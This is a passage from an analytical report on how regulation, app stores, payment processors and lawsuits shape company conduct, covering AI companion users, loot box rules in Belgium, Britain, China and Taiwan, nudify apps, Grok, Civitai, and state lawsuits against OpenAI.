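One participant was discussing a feeling with ChatGPT when it switched to a safety response, which had a different tone and a blue badge underneath. The participant felt stigmatized and objected to losing control over something they paid for, saying "it feels like a punishment". Another, a therapist, described the August model change as a companion "being ripped out of my arms". A third admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and found GPT-5 cold.

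These accounts suggest that not every demand from subscribers is pressure to lower standards. If someone depends on an AI companion, keeping it available may prolong the dependence, but removing it overnight can hurt them immediately. A provider that encourages attachment makes its later safety decisions more painful for users and more expensive for itself.

All 20 participants came from Reddit communities for people with AI companions, so the study missed those who had quit after a bad experience. Eom and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't show whether subscription apps treat users better or worse than other services. They suggest that a provider has a reason to preserve companionship when that is its main product, whereas a general chatbot's provider may disrupt relationships simply by updating its models.

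Participants did not generally want a service without rules. Several supported age limits, and one accepted intervention over suicide but not guardrails that would "neuter the personality of the AI". Another preferred the fixed warnings on Google's Gemini, which gave medical or legal caveats without changing the chatbot's tone. They disagreed about age checks. One objected to giving identity details to an outside company, and another, who worked with teenagers, thought teenagers would get around any check.

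Eom and colleagues recommend advance notice of major model changes, a way to appeal safety interventions, and data portability, which would let users take their chat history elsewhere. Portability would make losing a companion less painful. It would also make canceling easier, so a company that depends on companion subscriptions has a financial reason not to offer it.

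## What loot box rules changed in company conduct

Few laws yet limit how AI companies charge their users, so there is little evidence of how those companies would respond to such laws. There is more evidence about video game companies. Since the late 2010s, governments have banned loot boxes, required companies to publish the odds, or asked the industry to regulate itself, and researchers have checked what companies then did. Some of these rules put a lot of revenue at risk, while others required only a sentence in an app store listing.

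### When a random purchase counts as gambling

Gambling laws generally apply when there is a payment, an outcome decided by chance and a prize. A paid loot box clearly has the first two, so the legal argument is mostly about whether a virtual sword or football player counts as a prize.

Britain's Gambling Commission decided that loot boxes are not gambling if players can use the prizes only inside the game, and French regulators reasoned similarly, according to *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*. That paper objects that players regularly sell such items for real money on other websites. According to the law firm Keystone Law, loot boxes are not gambling under British law as long as players can't "cash out" what they win.

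*Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* explains that Belgium defines gambling much more broadly, to include every in-game purchase with a random result. The Dutch regulator also objected to some loot boxes in 2018, but the country's highest administrative court overturned its fine against the game company Electronic Arts (EA) in 2022. In Austria, three courts had sided with players by the time Meschik and colleagues wrote their paper.

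Researchers define loot boxes without reference to prizes. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) defines a paid loot box as any in-game purchase with real money that has a random element. The purchase doesn't have to look like a box, and players may pay with "gems" or another game currency bought earlier.

The British games industry's own definition is also broad enough to accidentally cover a *Minecraft* world that players buy once, where defeated enemies drop random items. Random picture cards sold by a companion app would fit either definition if the app counted as a game. But a careless extension to AI services could also cover every picture bought with credits, because image generation is always partly random.

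### Belgium's ban

In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator announced that paid loot boxes broke existing law and threatened to have companies prosecuted. Fines can reach €800,000. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao, who studies video game law, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still sold loot boxes.

In Britain, which had no ban, the equivalent figures were 77 in mid-2021 and 83 in January 2024. Belgium's ban therefore had no visible effect on how many top iPhone games sold loot boxes. It may still have reduced spending, which Xiao did not measure, because some large companies obeyed. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

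Other companies had little reason to fear punishment. Xiao and Lund argue that Belgium's regulator had enough money and staff to watch the traditional gambling industry, but not thousands of games run by companies based abroad. If a company puts its chance of receiving the maximum fine at one in a hundred, its expected penalty is €8,000, which a popular game could earn back quickly even in a small country. According to Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings in August 2022.

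### Published odds in China and Britain

China took a milder approach and required companies to publish the odds of each reward. In Britain, only Apple's app store rules required this. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2022) examined the 100 highest-grossing British iPhone games on June 21, 2021. Of the 75 that had loot boxes made by the game's own developer, 48 (64.0%) published odds somewhere in the game or on its website. An earlier study of top iPhone games in China found a rate of 95.6%.

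Xiao and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that law works better than self-regulation, which is too strong because the two samples contained different games from different markets. They also looked at games available in both countries, 94.3% of which published odds. Companies had apparently added the odds for China and left them in everywhere else.

This spillover also suggests that publishing odds did not greatly reduce sales. If it had, companies would have had a strong reason to remove the odds from the British version. Most left them in, so the lost revenue was probably smaller than the cost of maintaining two versions.

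Companies that published odds often made them hard to find. Only one of the 75 British games showed them automatically on the purchase page. In *8 Ball Pool*, a player had to open the settings menu, scroll to the bottom, press two more buttons and then search a web page that the company's homepage didn't link to. Despite China's law, most top games there also put the odds where players were unlikely to see them.

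### Self-regulation in Britain

In July 2022 the British government decided to let the industry try to regulate itself before passing a law. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles a year later and gave companies until July 18, 2024 to follow them. Three were easy to check. Companies had to mention loot boxes before players downloaded a game, publish the odds for every loot box, and stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent.

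Xiao and Lund selected the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on January 18, 2024, and again on the day of the deadline. They played each game for an hour, giving their age as 17 when prompted.

| Share of games with loot boxes | January list (83 games) | July list (81 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned loot boxes in the store listing | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Published odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
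| Published odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Asked for a parent's consent | 0% | 0% |

The 64.0% from 2021 is more comparable to the 63.0% than to the 8.6%, because the earlier study usually checked only one loot box per game. This comparison suggests that almost nothing changed in three years. The drop from 13.3% to 8.6% is a difference of four games, so it may not mean much.

Xiao and Lund's figure of zero for parental consent leaves out games that turned away anyone who admitted to being 17. Counting all of those games as compliant raises the July figure to 12.5%, but some of their age checks were easy to get past. *Coin Master*, for example, asked players to confirm that they were over 18 and offered no other button.

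Xiao and Lund also ignored Apple's "Ask to Buy" setting, which lets parents approve their children's purchases. They reasoned that parents usually see only a request to buy game currency, not that the child will spend it on loot boxes. Ukie objected to their ignoring the setting. Xiao and Lund's reading is fair for a rule about loot boxes, though a parent who refuses to buy the currency still prevents the child from buying loot boxes with it.

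On June 25, 2024, Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government a list, with screenshots, of games that were breaking the rules on listings or odds. When they checked again after the deadline, companies had corrected 11 of the 72 faulty listings and had not published the missing odds for any of the 70 games that lacked them. None of the reported games followed both rules, and all of them were still in Apple's store.

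Activision Blizzard King, EA and Take-Two had helped design the rules as members of the government's working group, but each had at least one game that broke them. Ukie had threatened to have such games removed from stores, but it could not remove them itself. Nobody could enforce the principle on parental consent, because it appeared in neither the app stores' rules nor the age rating guidelines.

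Nearly all of these measurements come from Xiao, who files complaints against game companies and calls for stricter laws. But he and Lund published their method and standard for good compliance in advance, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. Chris Chambers found the conclusions justified in his review but recommended less emotional language (published with Dienes, 2025, in *Self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes*).

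### Britain's enforcement notice and new plan

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the rule that store listings must mention loot boxes. It is funded by the industry, and its usual punishment is to publish a critical ruling on its website. In November 2025, it ruled against Kabam, whose listing for *Marvel Contest of Champions*, a game rated 12+, mentioned only "in-app purchases" (CMS's *ASA upholds complaint against Kabam Games over loot boxes*).

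The ASA's sister body issued a general warning in February 2026. ASA's *Enforcement Notice Disclosure of loot boxes in app stores* told publishers to review their Apple and Google store listings before active monitoring began on May 26. Listings should say something like "contains loot boxes" where people can see it without scrolling or opening another section. Every disclosure Xiao and Lund had found in 2024 was hidden behind a "more" button, so even the games they counted as compliant would have had to change.

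The results of the monitoring are unknown. The ASA keeps a public list of publishers that fail to promise a clear disclosure, and in August it was empty. That may be because publishers had fixed their listings or promised to, or because the ASA had not reached them yet. The ASA doesn't appear to have published a compliance rate, although one person could read the store listings of the top 100 games in a day or two.

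On December 4, the government published its own research on the industry's principles, based on surveys of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children. According to *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the department responsible, 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes and existing protections were not fully effective. Parental controls were widely available, but a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes.

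Ukie agreed to a new plan covering age checks, awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring. The plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will consider a law if progress is slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*). The government made much the same threat in 2022, but companies that ignored the first set of principles have lost little, which makes the new threat less convincing.

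### Genshin Impact and Valve

American authorities have relied on individual cases. Insurance Journal's *New York Sues Video Game Developer Valve* (2026) cites the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) January 2025 action against Cognosphere, the Singapore-based publisher of *Genshin Impact*, as an example of earlier regulation. Cognosphere settled for $20 million and agreed to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent and to disclose the odds and the real cost of its game currencies.

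The FTC accused Cognosphere of violating children's privacy law and misleading players about the cost and odds of winning rare prizes, so it did not have to prove that loot boxes were gambling. Yet the company's game *Genshin Impact* already published odds in 2021, behind a "details" button, according to Xiao and colleagues. A game can therefore count as compliant in a survey of disclosures while a regulator considers it deceptive. No independent check of whether Cognosphere has kept to the settlement seems to be public.

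New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve for illegal gambling in February 2026. Players of its game *Counter-Strike 2* pay to open a virtual case, and a spinning wheel settles on an item, much like a slot machine (AP's *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying 'loot boxes' promote gambling*). Players can sell what they win on Valve's own marketplace, which makes it easier to argue that the items are valuable prizes. James wants refunds for players and a fine of three times Valve's alleged illegal gains.

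Valve denies that its boxes are gambling and has asked the court to dismiss the case. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Valve argues that James's definition could also cover Pokémon cards and McDonald's Happy Meals, according to Insider Gaming's *Valve Cites Pokémon Cards, Happy Meals, and Labubus as Potential Collateral Damage*. The comparison with trading cards is reasonable, since people resell those too, but the company that prints the cards doesn't usually run the resale market. Players have also brought a class action in Washington state.

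### Laws that protect minors

Brazil has gone further than Britain by banning loot boxes by law in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. The ban is part of a children's online safety statute signed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026. A company can comply by removing the loot boxes or by keeping minors out, which requires reliable age checks. No one seems to have repeated Xiao's survey in Brazil, so it isn't clear whether companies are obeying this ban better than Belgium's.

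The European Commission proposed similar rules on November 11, 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s, but the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). In October, Norway's gambling regulator suggested three ways to change the legal definition of gambling to cover loot boxes (Wagner, 2026, *Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority Proposes Ways To Classify Lootboxes as Gambling*).

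### Whether published odds change spending

Even perfect compliance would do little good if players ignored the odds. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, a survey of Chinese players, found that most had seen published odds, but only 19.3% of the loot box buyers who had seen them said they bought fewer boxes as a result. People remember their spending poorly, and the survey had no comparison group that never saw the odds, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

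One explanation is that players can't work out what they want to know from the odds of a single draw, such as how much it would cost to build a competitive team. Vague odds are even less useful. In Britain, EA listed the chance of some rewards in its football game as "<1%". When South Korea began to legally require precise figures, EA disclosed a chance of 0.045%. A player who assumes the odds are close to 1% would expect to open about 100 packs to get the reward, but at 0.045% the average is about 2,200.

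Even precise odds might not affect the heaviest spenders. In the Japanese puzzle game described earlier, better chances of winning explained little of why heavy spenders bought boxes, so information about the prizes would probably matter more to ordinary players. A controlled experiment could settle this by showing the odds on the purchase page to half of a game's players and comparing what the two halves spend. Game companies routinely run such experiments, but none seems to have published one on displaying odds.

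Removing loot boxes might have a stronger effect. The small *Heroes of the Storm* study mentioned earlier had mixed results, but according to Zendle, players with more severe gambling problems reduced their spending by a larger percentage than other players.

Companies can also replace loot boxes with other charges. In 2019, Psyonix replaced the random crates in *Rocket League* with "blueprints", which show players the item and its price before they pay. Such a change may be an improvement even if revenue stays the same, because buyers know what they are getting. But no study appears to have measured how often companies make this change or whether heavy spenders end up paying less.

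The industry as a whole shows no sign of moving away from loot boxes. They appeared in 59% of the top iPhone games in Britain in early 2019, 75% in mid-2021 and 81% in July 2024, although the survey methods varied slightly. In case companies replace loot boxes with other sales methods, the European proposal would also ban the sale of pay-to-win items to minors and require real-money prices for game currencies.

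### Revenue or inattention

More than three-quarters of the games in the July 2024 sample did not mention loot boxes in their store listings, although adding this takes only a few minutes. Companies may have left it out to protect revenue, or they may have neglected it because nobody checks. The evidence supports both explanations.

Some companies do seem to have hidden odds deliberately. EA told British players that some odds were "<1%", though it evidently knew the precise figures. *Guns of Glory* listed its odds as "Very Low Chance", "Low Chance" and "Medium Chance", which suggests that someone knew about the rule and chose not to give numbers. In the clearest example, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon about 11.6 billion won in January 2024 for lowering odds in *MapleStory* without telling players.

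Other details suggest that companies left out odds through inattention. In many games, the main loot box had published odds while minor random purchases did not. A company trying to protect revenue would hide the odds of the boxes that earn the most. Several publishers also corrected their games soon after a complaint, before any regulator had ruled. Miniclip, for instance, added a button to *8 Ball Pool* that linked directly to the odds.

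Companies also seem more likely to disclose loot boxes when researchers have already studied their games. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 previously studied games mentioned loot boxes in their listings, compared with none of the 13 new ones. If the 19 disclosures had been spread randomly among the 81 games, the chance of none falling among the new games would be about 2%. But previously studied games also tend to be older and better known, which may explain part of the difference.

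The two explanations can also overlap. A game company probably checks its sales every day and its store listing at most once a year. The missing sentence can stay missing without anyone deciding to mislead players, but the company's revenue still determines what its staff pay attention to.

A regulator could test whether publishers break the rules through inattention or to protect revenue. It could send half of the offenders a polite reminder with instructions, and the other half the same letter with a credible threat of a fine. If both groups complied equally, inattention would be the likely cause. If only the threatened group complied, the companies must have had some reason to resist, and lost revenue would be the obvious candidate. The complaints that have worked so far don't settle this because each was both a reminder and a threat.

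Researchers could also compare compliance with loot box disclosure rules to compliance with equally simple rules that don't reduce sales, such as listing a contact address. If companies neglect both, a revenue motive isn't needed to explain the missing disclosures. If they neglect only the loot box rules, and do so most in games that depend most on loot boxes, the evidence for a revenue motive is much stronger. Internal documents would be even better evidence, especially if they showed that a company tested visible odds, found that they reduced purchases, and then decided to hide the odds.

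Researchers could run a similar test on companion apps by repeating the study of how they manipulate users who say goodbye. Testing the same apps again would show whether publicity alone was enough to change this behavior.

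## App stores and payment companies as enforcers with a share of the revenue

Apple and Google write the safety rules that most phone apps have to follow, and they can remove apps from their stores. Britain's games industry threatened to have games removed for breaking its loot box rules, but it needed the stores to do it. Apple and Google also take a commission on what users spend inside apps, so removing a profitable app costs the store money as well as the developer. Payment companies can cut off an AI service's income too, but they earn much less from each sale.

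### What the stores earn

Apple has traditionally taken 15 to 30% of digital purchases made inside apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026). Courts and regulators have since complicated the rates. Google's new fees started in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area on June 30. Developers now pay a service fee, plus another 5% if they use Google's billing system (Feng, *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*, 2026).

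This table shows standard rates for larger developers, including the 5%. The service fees come from FKKS's *Update Your App*, and the European rates come from eWeek's *Apple Simplifies EU App Store Fees, but Developers Face New Tradeoffs*.

| Store | Subscriptions | Credits and other one-off purchases | Purchases through a link to an outside website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 15% | 25% or 30% | 10% for subscriptions, 20% or 25% for the rest |
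| Apple, United States | 15% to 30% | 15% to 30% | Nothing since April 2025 |
| Apple, European Union | 26% | 26% | 15% |

The higher Google rates apply to users who installed the app before the new fees began. Apple also has a reduced European rate of 15%.

Google earns $15 from $100 of subscriptions and at least $25 from $100 of credits. It therefore earns more per dollar from credits, which have no spending limit, although the lower rate on subscriptions also gives developers a reason to sell those instead.

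### The rules and how the stores enforce them

Both stores review apps before listing them, and both require games that sell random items to disclose the odds of receiving them before players pay. Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app.

Google's and Apple's rules on sexual content differ in precision. Google Play bans "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", while Apple forbids "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. In October 2026 Apple explicitly banned undressing apps, including those disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), who campaigns on the issue for the feminist group UltraViolet, points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify'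 Apps* that Apple's older rules already prohibited them.

A store can reject an update, warn the developer or remove the app. But some developers wait until an app has passed review and then add the banned function in an update (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). Even after removal, an app can keep working on phones that already have it, as tests for Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access* (2026) showed.

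### Loot box labels in Taiwan

The stores' policies also require games to mention loot boxes on their store pages. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) covers the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Taiwan on September 7, 2025. The researchers played each game for an hour and found that 93 sold loot boxes. They report that 69% of these games said so on Apple's store and 45% on Google's. Neither percentage gives a whole number of games out of 93. If the researchers divided by all 100 games, the rates among the 93 are 74% and 48%.

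The gap between the stores is more informative than either rate, because a publisher that hides loot boxes to protect its sales has the same reason to do so in both. Unless the count includes games that Google Play doesn't carry, Apple probably asks for the label more effectively than Google or checks it more often.

Taiwanese law separately requires games to publish the odds of every item as a percentage and to warn players that a purchase doesn't guarantee a particular prize. Only 24.7% of the games with loot boxes published odds in the required form for every box found, and 23.7% showed the warning anywhere. Of the 71 games with no warning, 21 had copied the warning requirement into their terms and conditions, so someone at those companies knew about it.

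Companies followed Apple's labeling rule far more often than the legal rule on warnings, even though both require a sentence or less. This could be because Apple can remove a game from its store, but a store label may also be easier to add than a warning.

### Apps that undress people in photographs

The most detailed evidence on enforcement concerns "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexualized images. The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, published three reports on these apps in 2026. The second was *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*.

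| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it looked for apps | Search terms and a list from CNBC | Top ten results for seven search terms | Accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Apps found | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 18 of 46 results on Apple, 20 of 49 on Google | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| The apps' own revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

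The October figures don't show that the problem had grown thirtyfold. With 5.5 billion downloads, the list must include popular photo and video apps that most people use for something else. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) noted that the count also includes apps that could only put someone in a bikini or lingerie. The $3.9 billion is what the apps earned, although Sherman writes that Apple and Google made it. At a 30% commission, the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion.

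Publicity had quick effects. After the January report, Google removed 31 apps and Apple removed 27 or 28, depending on the source. Some of the remaining apps also improved. DreamFace and Collart no longer produced nudity when the group retested them for its April report, though they still put women in bikinis.

Yet the April report found that the stores were helping people find such apps. When a tester typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more of the apps. In three Apple searches, the top result was an ad for an app that could digitally undress women. Apple sells those ads, so it was earning money from them as well as from its share of the apps' revenue. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which offered to turn a portrait into a scene of "forced sex". Apple then removed 15 apps, and Google removed seven.

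An advocacy group that looks for bad apps will find some, so an independent audit is useful. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and tested the 155 apps that let users combine two pictures of their choice. They tried to put AI-generated faces onto nude bodies, paying for a subscription where necessary. This worked in 80% of the apps on Apple's store and 59% of those on Google's. None of the apps advertised this use.

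By April the stores met all three parts of the test for tolerated harm. They knew about the apps, could remove them within hours, and were still recommending similar ones.

### Age ratings and companion apps

Parental controls depend on age ratings, which depend largely on what developers tell the stores. Google says the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on its store, but developers supply the information. A developer can reach more customers by describing its app as harmless.

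Errors in age ratings also weaken the parental controls that rely on them. In the October tests, two of the four accounts were restricted to apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old. The restricted Apple account could still download 24 undressing apps and the restricted Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). When three senators raised the issue in November, Apple disputed that teenagers could still get such apps from its store (MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026)).

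Companion apps have the same problem. Talkie, one of the apps in the study of manipulative goodbyes, was rated 13 and up on Google Play in April, while Google was showing an ad for it to people who searched for "AI NSFW". Talkie refused to edit a photograph of a woman to make her topless but did put her in a red bikini. In November Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). The app had 11 million monthly users.

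The age rating of another iPhone app, Uncensored AI, went from 16 to 18 only after the Tech Transparency Project asked its developer about a topless image. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* counts almost 500 companion apps in the app stores. One of them, Linky AI, took in $700,000 in a month through in-app purchases while hosting crude imitations of well-known people.

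### Apple's private warning to Grok

In January 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk had dealt with the sexualized images (Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Both apps stayed in both stores. In the same period, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users.

Apple said nothing in public. In a letter to the senators that NBC News obtained in April, it said it had found that both X and Grok broke its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected an update to Grok and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version.

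MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) concludes that Apple instigated xAI's changes. The letter shows that Apple applied pressure, but several governments did too at the same time, and it's hard to say whose pressure led to the changes. Google doesn't appear to have publicly explained what it did.

Apple's pressure on the Grok app had mixed results. By the time of the Tech Transparency Project's April report, the app refused to undress women on both iPhone and Android, but NBC News could still get similar images out of Grok. xAI was also still selling the underlying model to other apps in the same store, including Uncensored AI. The topless image from that app came from xAI's model, and the app's developer said he hadn't known the model could produce such content.

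### Whether commissions explain weak enforcement

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may have been less vigilant because they earn money from these apps. The amounts make this doubtful, at least for individual apps. A 30% cut of the $117 million in the January report is $35 million, split between two companies over the apps' lifetimes. Apple's services division, which includes the App Store, takes in that much in about two and a half hours. The app WonderSnap had earned $50,000 in total, so the stores' share was at most $15,000, too little for either company to knowingly risk a scandal.

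Commissions could still affect enforcement indirectly. A store decides how many reviewers to hire and how long to hold up new apps, and stricter review would delay thousands of harmless apps that together bring in a lot of money. Meta made this kind of calculation about scam ads, according to its internal documents. No comparable documents about undressing apps have come out of Apple or Google, so an indirect effect is plausible but unproven.

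The number of apps better explains some failures. Apple said it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024, or about 21,000 a day, and some developers work hard to fool it. In November it removed 19 apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features, part of a network built to get past its reviewers (AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026)). But volume doesn't explain why the stores' search boxes suggested terms that led to such apps, or why Apple sold ads for them. The face-swap audit's test was also simple enough for a reviewer to run on every app of that type.

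Vague rules don't seem to explain much either. Google's rule mentioned undressing apps long before Apple's did, yet in the April searches, about 40% of the apps that came up in each store could undress someone. The audit found fewer unsafe apps on Google's store, so precise wording may help a little. It would help most with images of people in bikinis, where there is disagreement about what Google's policy allows. The lawyer for one app, Reface, said Google had confirmed that the app complied, while the Tech Transparency Project considers similar images a violation.

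Apple may have kept Grok in the App Store because it feared antitrust complaints. xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favoring ChatGPT, and removing Grok five months later would have looked like retaliation. But antitrust law also gave Apple a reason to enforce its rules. Apple defends its control of the App Store by arguing that its review keeps people safe, and the senators warned that tolerating Grok would undermine this argument in court. Fear of antitrust complaints can't explain why small apps from unknown developers remained available, since those developers were unlikely to sue.

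Political risk could also explain Apple's treatment of Grok. Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, soon after the US Justice Department demanded its removal in October 2025, but it gave Grok more than one chance to fix its violations. However, this comparison involves only two apps, and Apple also warned some small developers before removing anything.

In each of these cases, the stores acted after outsiders named particular apps. Journalists and researchers prompted the removals in January, April and November, and a legal action preceded those in July (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). Talkie was removed even though it had millions of users. The expected damage from publicity and lawsuits seems to have influenced the stores more than the commission they stood to lose.

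Researchers could use the lists they already have to test whether commissions affect enforcement. If so, the apps that earn the most should stay available longest after someone reports them.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Stripe, a large payment processor, charges American businesses a standard fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $20 purchase that is 88 cents, much of which goes to banks and card networks, while Apple can take up to $6. A processor therefore loses little by dropping a risky customer, while keeping one can be expensive. In 2022, for example, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Visa over payments to the owner of Pornhub.

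Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and buy a currency called Buzz to generate pictures. Many of the models reproduced the faces of real people, and the news site 404 Media repeatedly showed that people used them to make sexual images without consent.

By Civitai's account, its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to compromise by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving diapers or bodily fluids, and by stopping people from earning money with the likenesses of real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor left anyway, a day before the cutoff Civitai had announced to users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

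On May 22 Civitai went further and removed every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said this was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and it applied even to images mild enough for a PG film rating, such as an ordinary portrait of a politician. Most of those mild images were surely lawful, as was at least some of the fetish material.

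Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe as a reason for the ban, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But laws against nonconsensual sexual images don't require a website to delete harmless portraits, so the payment companies are probably why the ban was so broad.

The ban also moved some of the problem to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. Users organized to save the models before they disappeared, and more than 5,000 turned up there (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Civitai later launched a separate site without sexual content for customers who wanted to pay by card.

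Low fees don't guarantee strict enforcement. Stripe once processed Civitai's payments even though Stripe's own rules banned adult businesses, 404 Media reported in *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. When payment companies do act, they can be indiscriminate. They see a merchant and its transactions rather than each picture, so a blanket ban is cheaper than judging individual cases. 404 Media, which had exposed the abuse on Civitai, objected in *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* when payment companies put similar pressure on the independent games store Itch.io.

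An app store, by contrast, can examine an app closely and remove only that app, but it often does so only after someone complains.

### When apps bill outside the store

When someone buys credits through Apple's payment system, Apple collects the money and passes on the developer's share. The card company deals with Apple and may know nothing about the app. An undressing app in the store can therefore avoid the scrutiny that Civitai faced. If the same app sends customers to its own website to pay, it needs its own payment processor, which can refuse it. Billing outside the store adds a second enforcer and reduces the store's conflict of interest.

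How far it reduces the conflict depends on the fees. In the United States, Apple has collected nothing on purchases through outside links since April 2025, because a court found that its earlier 27% fee violated an injunction won by the game company Epic Games. Apple has asked to charge 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small businesses (MLex, *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases*, 2026). The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case (MacRumors, *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent*, 2026). An appeals court has said that any fee should not cover security and privacy (MacRumors, *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links*, 2025), so Apple may have to pay for protecting those apps' users out of other income.

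The American ruling also makes it possible to test the commission argument, though no one seems to have done so. Apple lost its share of some apps' sales but can still remove those apps. If commissions make Apple lenient, it should since have become stricter with apps that collect most of their money through outside links than with apps that still use its payment system.

A service that runs only on the web avoids the app stores' reviews, age ratings and commissions, but gives up their search results and an easy way to reach new users. Card companies then become the main private enforcers, and a provider can try to avoid them as well. When Civitai lost its card processor, it promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

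## Lawsuits and laws that raise the cost of harm

Courts are harder for companies to avoid than app stores or card companies. A large enough judgment or fine can make a harmful practice unprofitable under any revenue model, so companies may adopt some safeguards because of liability rather than how they make money.

### Expected penalties and lost revenue

If losing a lawsuit would cost a provider F and a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of losing one from p₀ to p₁, the safeguard saves the provider an average of (p₀ − p₁) × F a year. A provider that cares only about money will adopt the safeguard if this saving exceeds the yearly profit it gives up by doing so.

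In the earlier example, a nightly cutoff cost the ad-funded chatbot $160,000 a month, or $1.92 million a year. If that company faced a possible $20 million judgment, the cutoff would have to reduce the yearly chance of that judgment by 9.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the judgment were $200 million, a reduction of one percentage point would be enough.

In practice, liability often puts less pressure on companies because cases take years and a family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Few people will sue over lost sleep or $300 of overspending. Liability will therefore probably do more to prevent suicides and sexual messages to children than to reduce ordinary overuse, unless a state or a class action combines many small losses into one case. It can also discourage companies from studying their heaviest users, because the research creates documents that could later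 prove they knew about a harm.

Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. AI companies have a weaker claim to this protection than social networks because their own chatbots generate the replies. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI also declined, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

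### State lawsuits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. According to Stan, the state wants to hold CEO Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars. Personal liability could change decisions that company fines wouldn't, because executives can't pass the cost on to shareholders as easily.

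On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. They used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

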